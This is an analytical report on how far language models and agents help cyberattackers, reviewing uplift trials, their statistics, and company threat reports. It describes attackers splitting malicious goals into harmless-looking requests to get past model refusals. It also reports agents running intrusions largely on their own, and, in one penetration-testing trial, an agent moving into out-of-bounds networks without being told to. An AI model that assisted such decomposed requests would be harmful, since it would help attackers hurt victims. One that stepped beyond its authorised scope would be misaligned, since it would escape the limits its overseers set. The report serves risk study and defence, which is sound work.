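
Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged that an assistant that answers over 90% of an attacker's questions and gets about half of them right poses only a moderate risk, because they also considered how many attackers would use such help (four factors) and how much damage it would add (three factors).

| Factor | Question | Their judgement of chat assistants |
|---|---|---|
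| Adoption: cost | Do attacks become much cheaper? | No significant saving |
| Adoption: scale | Can one attacker reach many more victims? | No dramatic increase |
| Adoption: ease of use | Can people with little skill use it? | Somewhat, but complete novices still can't carry out a whole attack |
| Adoption: evasion | Does it help attackers avoid existing defences? | No reason to expect a change |
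| Impact: users | Would capable and dangerous groups want it? | Yes, along with many others |
| Impact: novelty | Does it make new kinds of attack possible? | No, it speeds up known techniques |
| Impact: more attackers | Does it bring in many new people? | Not substantially |

Phishing is their main example of a capability that did not have the expected effect. Models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's figures rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a free provider of web addresses. Writing emails may not have been what limited phishing. This supports the general argument, but counts of reported attacks can't show whether each email fooled more people, and attackers may have needed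 more time to adopt the new tools.

The ratings are judgements, and there is no rule for combining them. The cost rating is debatable. Elsewhere, the paper cites a 2024 estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that AI did tasks within its ability for about one-thirtieth of the cost of human labour. But a large saving on small technical questions might make little difference to the cost of a whole attack, which is hard to know without data on how attackers spend their time.

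Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote that they would be more concerned by a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or by an easily available tool that automated part of an attack. Building a capable agent still took considerable skill in early 2025, but according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, users with no security expertise can now solve certain capture-the-flag challenges in less than an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The "moderate" verdict therefore applies to people putting questions to the models of the time in a chat window, and shouldn't be extended to agents.

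One objection to the approach is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test many and treat high scores as an early warning. The paper accepts that its list of factors is probably incomplete, but replies that researchers have limited time and must choose what to test. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats a high score as a measure of harm.

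### Beginners with model-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, comes closer to measuring uplift because it included a comparison group. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code. The 2026 benchmark has eight tasks across five ATT&CK tactics, all within reach of a beginner with few resources, and it split harmful goals into harmless-looking requests. Ten models from four families rarely refused these requests, even when they identified the safety problem in a separate test. Most wrote complete code, and the most usable code came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

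The researchers then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks. Some had help from model-written code, while others had only the internet.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps completed with model-written code | 0.88 | 0.16 to 1.71 |
| Chance that an attempt with the code gets further than one without it | 59% | 46% to 72% |

For the second measure, 50% would mean no difference. The two results point the same way, but only the first is statistically significant. The first pools individual attempts, whereas the second combines the results of eight tasks, which is a small number to generalise from. The group with the code got further in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 7% of the time.

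An extra step could let a beginner finish a break-in that was almost complete, or only slightly improve a very poor chance of success, so extra steps can't be counted as extra break-ins. The study also doesn't give an uplift figure for naming groups or mapping techniques, because it tested working code, the fourth of the five levels of output.

Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be chance. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, the low group would include some who were unlucky and would have done better on a second attempt anyway. A comparison group that attempted the tasks twice using only the internet would show how much of the improvement came from the code.

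## Trials with people and with agents

Che and colleagues tested whether pieces of model-written code helped novices. Other researchers have run trials with whole chatbots and agents. In a trial that ended in January 2026, chatbots made little measurable difference to whether people could complete an attack. By April, an agent could solve the same challenges almost unaided.

### How an uplift trial works

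Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model would help people break into Alder Vale. They build identical copies of the hospital's network, one for each volunteer. Skill strongly affects who succeeds, so they first test everyone and sort them into novices and people with technical experience. Within each skill level, they randomly assign half the people to use the model and half to the comparison group. Sorting people first keeps most of the experienced ones from landing in the same group by chance, and it lets the researchers estimate uplift separately for each level.

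Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. But nobody assigned the agents at random. The beginners who used them may already have been weaker than the beginners who didn't, so the comparison can't show that agents made any team perform worse.

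The comparison group must also avoid language models, which is hard now that search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group then succeeds 25% of the time, and the researchers measure an uplift of 15 percentage points instead of 20.

Participants who are given a model may use it badly. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people with an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking competition. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it suggests that poor prompting limited novices, who often wrote vague prompts or kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. The researchers also ran agents on their own on the same 17 new challenges.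 The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. A trial that gives novices a chatbot therefore measures their prompting as well as the model, and an hour of training beforehand could change the result.

The tasks need to be moderately difficult. If nobody can finish them, or everybody can, both groups get the same score and the model appears to make no difference. The time limit also affects the result. A one-hour trial mostly tests what people can already do, while a trial of several days would give them time to learn from the model or the internet.

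Researchers must also decide what to count. Completing the whole attack is closest to real harm, but few novices manage it. Counting completed steps, as Che and colleagues did, gives more data but says less about break-ins. It is best to name the main outcome in advance. With three attacks and two skill levels there are already six comparisons, and even a useless model would produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time if the comparisons were independent:

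1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials about the problems they meet (*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, 2026). The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that keep track of versions. Shared tasks would make hacking trials easier to compare, since most have used different tasks. Tracking versions would help because a company may update its chatbot during a trial that lasts several months.

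### Meta's volunteers in 2024

An early trial in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* involved 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a practice attack without a language model, then an hour with Llama 3 405B on a different attack of similar difficulty. The attacks had several phases, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges on a machine.

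With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished either attack. One expert wrote that the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits.

The order of the two sessions makes the result harder to interpret. Everyone used the model in the second session, after an hour of practice, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. However, some sessions may have run into participants' meetings, which would make it look less helpful. The researchers acknowledge both problems, which they could have avoided by having half the participants start with the model.

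This trial is now mainly of historical interest. In 85 runs without human help, Meta's models never exploited the target machine, so they probably had little hacking ability that the volunteers could use.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half with access to AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting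 vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains.

| Result with AI, compared with no AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder attack chains | Almost nobody did, with or without AI | Almost nobody did, with or without AI |

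The differences in completing whole chains and in speed were generally not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as limited, both for uplift on a complete attack and for novices gaining more.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it made every later step easier. This fits the expectation that explanations help newcomers most. But nearly everyone got stuck on the harder chains, which limits how useful a good start would be to a criminal.

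The speed figures can mislead because they cover only the people who finished. In an invented example, four novices attempt a task. Without AI, two finish in 3 and 5 hours, an average of 4, and the other two fail. With AI, the first two would finish in 2 and 3 hours and the other two in 7 and 8. The average is now 5 hours, so AI appears to slow people down although it helped all four. A fairer method compares the share of each whole group that has finished after each hour.

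Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals made these participants less efficient, according to Aguirre and colleagues, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The same models might have helped more without refusals. To find out, RAND would have needed another group with unrestricted versions.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

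A result is statistically significant, by the usual standard, if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A small trial can easily miss a real effect. Researchers can estimate this risk in advance by calculating the trial's power, which is the probability of a significant result if the effect is real. They usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

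n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and 0.84 from the 80% target. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed without AI, which is an assumed figure and not RAND's. To detect a gain of 18 points, a trial needs about 100 people per group:

n = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.18² ≈ 96

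Detecting a gain of 5 points requires about 1,100 people per group, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. A trial of 157 people has about 78 per group. If half of them were novices, which is also an assumption, the trial would have about 39 novices with AI and 39 without.

| True gain, from a 20% baseline | People needed per group | Power with 78 per group | Power with 39 per group |
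|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | About 100 | 71% | 43% |
| 10 points | About 290 | 31% | 18% |
| 5 points | About 1,100 | 12% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, a trial with 39 novices per group would miss a real gain of 18 points more often than not. For example, 8 of 39 novices might succeed without AI and 15 of 39 with it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 38 points. It includes zero, so the result is not significant, but its upper end would mean that the success rate nearly tripled. For a measured gain of 5 points, the interval would run from about −14 to 24.

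These intervals overlap too much to show whether novices gain more than technical people. The gains of 18 and 5 points differ by 13 points, with an interval from roughly −14 to 40. Settling this would take a much larger trial than showing that AI helps novices at all.

To show that uplift is small, a trial needs a narrow interval close to zero. An interval from −2 to 3 points would be good evidence that a model hardly changes the success rate. The verdict "no significant uplift" is less informative than the interval, because it would also apply to an interval from −2 to 38 points.

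If almost everyone in a trial fails at the harder attack chains, the trial can rule out a high success rate, but not a low one that would matter once many people try. Suppose none of 78 people with AI completes a chain. The true success rate could still be almost 4%, because at that rate a group of 78 would have no successes about 5% of the time. Among 1,000 real attempts, that rate would produce nearly 40 successful intrusions.

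### The same challenges with an agent

In 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The people in the first trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The prompts for the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers mainly stepped in when a process stopped responding.

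This retest had no novices and no comparison group, so it doesn't give an uplift figure. But a novice could probably have done the same. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, and notes that a chatbot can help with the installation. If that's right, uplift on the harder attack chains has gone from too small to measure to nearly 100 percentage points, at least for people who would otherwise have failed.

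RAND changed the models and the way people used them at the same time. Both affected results in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied. Agents avoided the poor prompting that limited people's results, but when Tang and colleagues ran agents with weaker models, different designs all did about equally badly. Giving novices the newer models in an ordinary chat window would help separate the two effects.

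A null result from 2025 therefore applies to the models and tools of 2025. In a similar case in biology, a 2025 trial found that chatbots didn't help novices with laboratory work. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the transcripts with colleagues and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The original trial could have been sound and still been a poor guide to the effect of models a year later.

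In one of RAND's tests, a model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the target. Researchers have to reset their machines between runs to prevent this. Similarly, if the victim of a real intrusion hasn't fully cleaned up, a second attacker's agent might find and use the first attacker's way in, and investigators would then have trouble working out who did what.

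### What practice networks leave out

The challenges in RAND's studies had no defenders. At a real hospital, an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access halfway through, and someone may fix the weakness that let them in. RAND argues that future tests need active defenders, although adding them makes a test more expensive and makes its result depend on their skill. It also points out that AI may be helping real defenders, which a test of attack alone can't measure.

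AISI describes similar gaps in its own practice networks, which have lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Without a penalty for alerts, an agent can guess passwords for hours, although doing so on a monitored network might end the attack within minutes.

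Practice networks also usually contain weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. This objection is now somewhat weaker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened without planting a route through it. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and describes the network as the most difficult AISI had built. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

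A trial on a hardened network that no one is watching doesn't measure how much good defenders would reduce an agent's success. The reduction may be considerable. In the experiment with agents given group profiles, replacing a weak defending agent with a stronger one roughly halved the number of machines the attackers took over on one network.

### Experienced testers with an agent

In the same year, a trial in China tested people with much more experience. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people who had done penetration testing (trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). They grouped the participants into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to receive Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They prohibited the other person from using any language model.

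Everyone had eight hours to test a private copy of the same network. Its outer zone was reachable from outside, and a firewall separated off the office, operations and core networks. Participants received an entry address and a list of what they were allowed to test. Experts checked each reported weakness against the evidence and gave it 1 to 8 points for severity. For comparison, the team ran the agent once with no person guiding it.

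| Measure | People with the agent | People without it | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |
| Tested something out of bounds | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | Yes |

The person with the agent had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the agent made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The 50-point difference in reaching the internal networks has a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 70 points, calculated from the published counts without using the pairing. The interval is wide, but even a 20-point gain is large.

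RAND's trial had nearly four times as many people as Yu and colleagues' trial and mostly found nothing significant. The smaller trial could succeed because, according to the power calculation, detecting a rise from 15% to 65% takes only about 11 people per group. The effect was probably larger in Yu and colleagues' trial because the participants were more skilled, they had an agent that could run commands, and the model was newer. Yu and colleagues also chose this combination of agent and model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing with safety objections, whereas refusals slowed many people in RAND's trial.

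The agent alone scored higher than the average person with an agent but never got past the outer zone. It kept working on one application and collected many findings there. Of the 13 people who reached the internal networks with the agent's help, 12 entered through a different application, and one of them had told the agent to switch to it after the first stalled. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it found a way in after the participant told it to keep exploring. A third participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. These examples suggest that human judgement still helped, though one run is too few to show what the agent could do alone.

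The highest score, 158, came from someone working without a model. The group without a model also found one critical and ten high-severity weaknesses that nobody using the agent reported. A skilled person can evidently still beat the average agent user by a wide margin, although we don't know what this person would have scored with the agent.

Testing out of bounds matters more for a hired tester than for a criminal. People with the agent took 505 out-of-bounds actions, and people without it took 8. Four participants accounted for 87% of the 505. In some cases the agent found a new part of the network and began testing it without being told to. In another, the agent suggested a prohibited network and treated the participant's selection of it as permission. If Alder Vale hired a tester who used the agent, the agent might move from the test machines into a system that wards depend on. Yu and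 colleagues recommend enforcing the limits through network controls, because written instructions and human supervision didn't reliably work.

The gains may not carry over to other settings, because the trial used one network and one model. Its participants ranged from people with practical project experience to veterans of real operations, so it did not measure the effect on complete beginners. Reaching an internal machine is also only part of what a ransomware gang has to do.

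### A trial of naming and mapping

None of these trials isolates the effect of naming threat groups or mapping attack techniques. Each gave participants a model that could also explain error messages, write code and, with an agent, run it. If participants with a model got further, we can't tell how much the names of threat groups contributed, if anything. Participants also already had a target, so they had little reason to ask, for example, who had attacked hospitals before.

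A trial with three groups could separate these effects. All three would have the internet and the same copy of Alder Vale's network.

| Group | Help from a model | Does the model name groups and map techniques? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | None | — |
| Restricted model | Explanations, code and troubleshooting | No |
| Full model | Explanations, code and troubleshooting | Yes |

The difference between the restricted model and the internet alone measures the model's other help. The uplift from naming and mapping is the remaining difference:

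uplift from naming and mapping = P(success with the full model) − P(success with the restricted model)

The trial would deliberately let people with the restricted model look up Wizard Spider on MITRE's page, because a real attacker could do so too. It would therefore measure what a developer could prevent by withholding these answers, not how useful the facts would be if they were secret.

The hard part is building the restricted model, because many technique names are also ordinary descriptions of what to do. A model that couldn't mention password spraying would be worse at explaining passwords, so the trial would also measure the loss of technical help. A workable rule is to withhold group names, ATT&CK identifiers and statements about which group uses which technique, but answer questions about the techniques themselves. The model should decline briefly and carry on with the rest of the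 request. If it ended the conversation, people might lose time or stop trusting it, and the full model would look better for reasons unrelated to the withheld information. Participants shouldn't know which version they have.

The difference between the two models is probably close to zero, and showing this convincingly takes many people. If the success rate is 20% with both models, the trial needs about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a gain of 5 points or more. Ruling out a gain of 10 points would take about 250 in each group. Researchers could start with agents, because they can repeat a run many times. At less than $20 for a set of challenges like RAND's, 1,000 runs would cost less than $20,000 per group. The challenges would have to be harder, though, since an agent that already solves everything can't do better when given a threat group's name.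 The agents would also need the same rules for web searches, or the restricted one could look the answer up.

The researchers should record what people ask. Suppose only one in five participants asks about a threat group, and the answer raises those people's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The average across all participants in that arm of the trial rises by only 2 points, which would take about 6,500 people per arm to detect. If almost nobody asks, that suggests people attacking a network don't feel they need such answers.

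Some uses, such as imitating another group, also need a different outcome from breaking in. A second task could ask participants to leave evidence on an isolated network that points to a particular group. Analysts who don't know the assignment would then say whom they suspect, and the outcome would be the share who choose that group. A third task could give the same three options to hospital security staff who have to write an exercise or find gaps in their alarms, and independent reviewers would score the results. Naming and mapping seem more likely to make a difference in these two tasks than in a break-in.

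## What attackers have asked models to do

Companies that run language models can review what attackers have asked the models to do. Anthropic has compiled counts from such records, while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly describe individual cases. The records show what kinds of help attackers wanted when they chose their own tasks, whereas researchers choose the tasks in a trial. However, measuring uplift requires a controlled trial.

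### How Anthropic counted

Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and the company's investigators had found them. The team kept 832 accounts whose records had enough detail to match to ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and assigned identifiers from version 18 of the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

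An observation here is a label on something a person did with Claude, whether or not it was a step in a real attack. If someone asks for a program that copies saved passwords from a browser, disguises itself to evade antivirus software and uploads what it finds, that one request could produce four observations even if nobody ever runs the program: malware development, theft of stored passwords, obfuscation and exfiltration.

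| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | About 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (spreading inside a network) | 6.5% |

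Most of these accounts wanted working code, the fourth of the five levels of output. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more to prepare an attack than to adapt once they are inside a network. They may be right, but the low figure could partly reflect how few attackers got into a network, since those who didn't had no reason to ask about lateral movement.

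The techniques were mostly familiar. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches used 11 months of Anthropic's data, and according to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This suggests that few of these attackers were getting unusual techniques from models. It doesn't show that models steer people towards ordinary methods, because uncommon techniques are also rare in attacks without AI.

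### A score that adds instead of multiplying

To decide which accounts were most worrying, the team gave each one a score from 0 to 100:

score = threat (0–35) + model's contribution (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded their skill from their prompts and use of tools. The model's contribution depends on how much it could enable the harm. Coding agents and direct programming access get more points because they can automate actions. Impact covers actual or potential consequences, which Anthropic's safety software and investigators judged.

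A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential fails. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, including those that haven't yet been used to hurt anyone.

Suppose one account holder tells Claude they want to extort Alder Vale and gets working ransomware. Investigators find no sign that anyone has used it and give no points for impact. A petty fraudster with another account gets a little help and tricks one person. The multiplied score for each account is the product of the three fractions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

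| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware author | 28 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 0 of 30 | 58 | 0 |
| Petty fraudster | 14 of 35 | 7 of 35 | 6 of 30 | 27 | 1.6 |

With multiplication, investigators would look at the fraudster first and have no reason to look at the ransomware author, whereas addition puts the ransomware author well ahead. The same reasoning applies when intent is missing, as in Guru and colleagues' example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent.

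An account can get a high score without causing any harm, partly because potential consequences also earn points, so a rise in scores doesn't mean that attacks did more damage. Nor is a score of 60 twice as dangerous as a score of 30. The weights are a matter of judgement, though the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on how skill is graded. When the team left skill out, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (rank correlation 0.96).

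### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split evenly between the two periods, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 16 to 29 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A more serious possibility is a change in which accounts Anthropic caught. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 low-risk accounts and 500 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 20% of each kind, or 200 and 100, so 33% of the accounts it catches are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 200 low-risk accounts, but better detection finds 51% of the higher-risk ones, or 255. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

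Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. To explain all of it, detection of higher-risk accounts would have to become about two and a half times as good relative to detection of the others. That would be a big improvement in six months, so better detection may explain only part of the rise. Selecting accounts with detailed records could have had a similar effect if investigators documented serious cases more thoroughly later in the year.

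Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports a change in what people asked for. Account discovery, which means listing the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The report interprets this as a move from getting into networks to working inside them. But someone can ask for a script that lists accounts long before breaking into anything, and both changes are small compared with the rise of 23 points in the share of riskier accounts. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

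More capable models might also have raised the scores, since a better answer to the same request contributes more to the harm. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would come from improvements in Claude rather than changes in what people ask it to do.

Guru and colleagues go further, writing that more attackers are using AI and that it helps them run more sophisticated operations more easily. The company chose the accounts in its sample for their detailed records, so the sample can't show how many attackers there are. Without a comparison group, the study also can't support the claim that AI makes these operations easier.

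The study is much stronger evidence that particular uses occur than of how common they are among attackers. If its count is right, at least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and others may have gone unnoticed. Those 54 are 6.5% of the 832 accounts studied, a share that can't be applied to attackers in general.

### Why counting techniques missed GTG-1002

Among the banned accounts, the number of techniques used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Anthropic also reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply code for a technique that the person asking has never tried, so a long list of techniques is no longer strong evidence that an attacker is skilled and dangerous, as security teams often assume.

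The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because investigators who see someone moving through a victim's network will naturally judge the intent clearer and the consequences worse.

GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, had the maximum score of 100. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors it has seen abusing AI.) The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and several low-risk accounts used more.

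The operators had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security testing tools so that it could run them itself. It scanned the victims' public systems, exploited a flaw in a web server and collected keys and passwords from one network. It then used them to reach other parts of the victim's cloud systems, and selected and compressed internal documents to steal. It changed its approach when it encountered systems nobody had anticipated. A person chose the overall direction and ordered the final download.

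MSSP Alert's *Google* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt. The 80% to 90% figure doesn't show how many victims the group would have reached if people had done all the work.

GTG-1002 exploited a server, stole passwords and moved through a network, and a list of those techniques would look much the same if a person had typed every command. The list would leave out the main differences for a defender, which are speed and how many organisations a small team can attack at once. Guru and colleagues expect this kind of autonomy to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future, though one campaign can't establish that.

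### Attackers who study published security material

Reading about threat groups is not among the main uses in Anthropic's study. By contrast, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for May, from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports that attackers most often use language models as other people do, to do research and solve problems in their work.

The two companies may both be right, because their evidence differs. Anthropic counted an account under each type of use it made of Claude at least once. An attacker who asked fifty questions about how things work and requested malware only twice would therefore appear in its figures as a malware developer. In addition, 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, which people mainly use for programming. Google describes how attackers use Gemini and what its investigators find in other companies' networks.

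"Research" also covers many activities unrelated to threat intelligence. According to Google, attackers have asked models who works in a company's finance and security departments, and one tried to identify the computer a particular person used. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean operators who used AI to read job advertisements and tailor false identities to them. Attackers use such requests to get information about the target, which a group profile leaves out.

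The clearest examples of attackers studying published security material involve vulnerabilities. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, saw the North Korean group it calls Emerald Sleet use language models to research publicly reported vulnerabilities, including one from 2022 in a Windows support tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that several state-backed groups did similar research in late 2025.

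Google saw another North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different published vulnerabilities and check whether sample exploits for them worked. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. It has no comparison group to test this, but the judgement is plausible because the work is tedious and easy to divide into small pieces.

Some attackers also experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which researchers reported to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. The add-on gives the model this material so that it examines new code as an experienced specialist might. Every case was already public, but no person could keep 85,000 of them in mind while reading a program. A model may well make public facts more useful in this way, which people who make the argument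 from public information tend to overlook.

These examples don't apply easily to questions about threat groups. A vulnerability report can lead directly to an attack because it identifies a flaw that may still exist in somebody's system, whereas a report on Wizard Spider describes what a gang did to earlier victims. APT45's work also went beyond research, because checking that an exploit works means handling working code.

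Requests to explain a technique fall between these two. Microsoft reports that attackers who have already broken in use AI to explore next steps and to understand unfamiliar systems. It also describes attackers who pose as security analysts or students, and gives the example of a supposed student asking how a common type of network server works. Real students ask the same question, so a model can't tell from the wording whether it came from an attacker.

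### Requests for code

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes three hacking cases in which people mainly wanted help with code and phishing emails. A Russian-speaking developer used several ChatGPT accounts to work on malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking parts and probably assembled them elsewhere. Korean-speaking operators spread their work over many accounts, each with its own narrow task. Operators who wrote in Chinese asked for phishing emails in several languages, fixes for their malware, and help installing well-known scanning tools.

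In the Russian and Korean cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the attackers abilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources. It reached a similar conclusion about the Chinese-language group, whose members understood some finer points of encryption but still protected their malware's traffic with a single fixed key. These findings support the argument from public information, but OpenAI looked only for new abilities. The Chinese-language operators mainly wanted to do familiar work faster, which would be uplift in speed.

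Microsoft similarly reported in March 2026 that most malicious use of AI consisted of producing text, code or media, while people kept control of the aims, the targets and the decision to attack. It had seen early experiments with agents, but not on a large scale.

Google found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown flaw against many victims at once, and has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit it. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check in a widely used administration program. Google never saw any conversation between the criminals and a model, but inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, lengthy explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini.

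### Models in live operations

A model can also take part in the attack. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs. In May 2026, Google described a suspected Chinese group that had used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. The agents kept a running record of their findings, chose which tool to use next and checked possible weaknesses, with little human supervision.

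CyberInsider reports a criminal case from Google's next update, in which one actor used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. That figure leaves out any time the actor spent preparing the agents, and it would be more informative alongside the time a comparable operation took without them.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for November (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. These cases and GTG-1002 suggest that Microsoft's observation from March is out of date. They don't show what share of attackers now work this way, since companies have good reason to write about the most advanced cases they find.

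Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. It also tries to estimate uplift, which it defines as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. This definition is close to the one used in trials, but investigators can see only what an attacker did with Claude and have to guess what the same person would have done without it.

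### No count of questions about threat groups

These reports don't contain enough data to calculate how often attackers ask about threat groups, published techniques or security companies' reports. Anthropic counts techniques in selected accounts and doesn't separate requests for explanations from requests for code. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025, including some that ran scams or political influence campaigns. Google and Microsoft mostly give examples.

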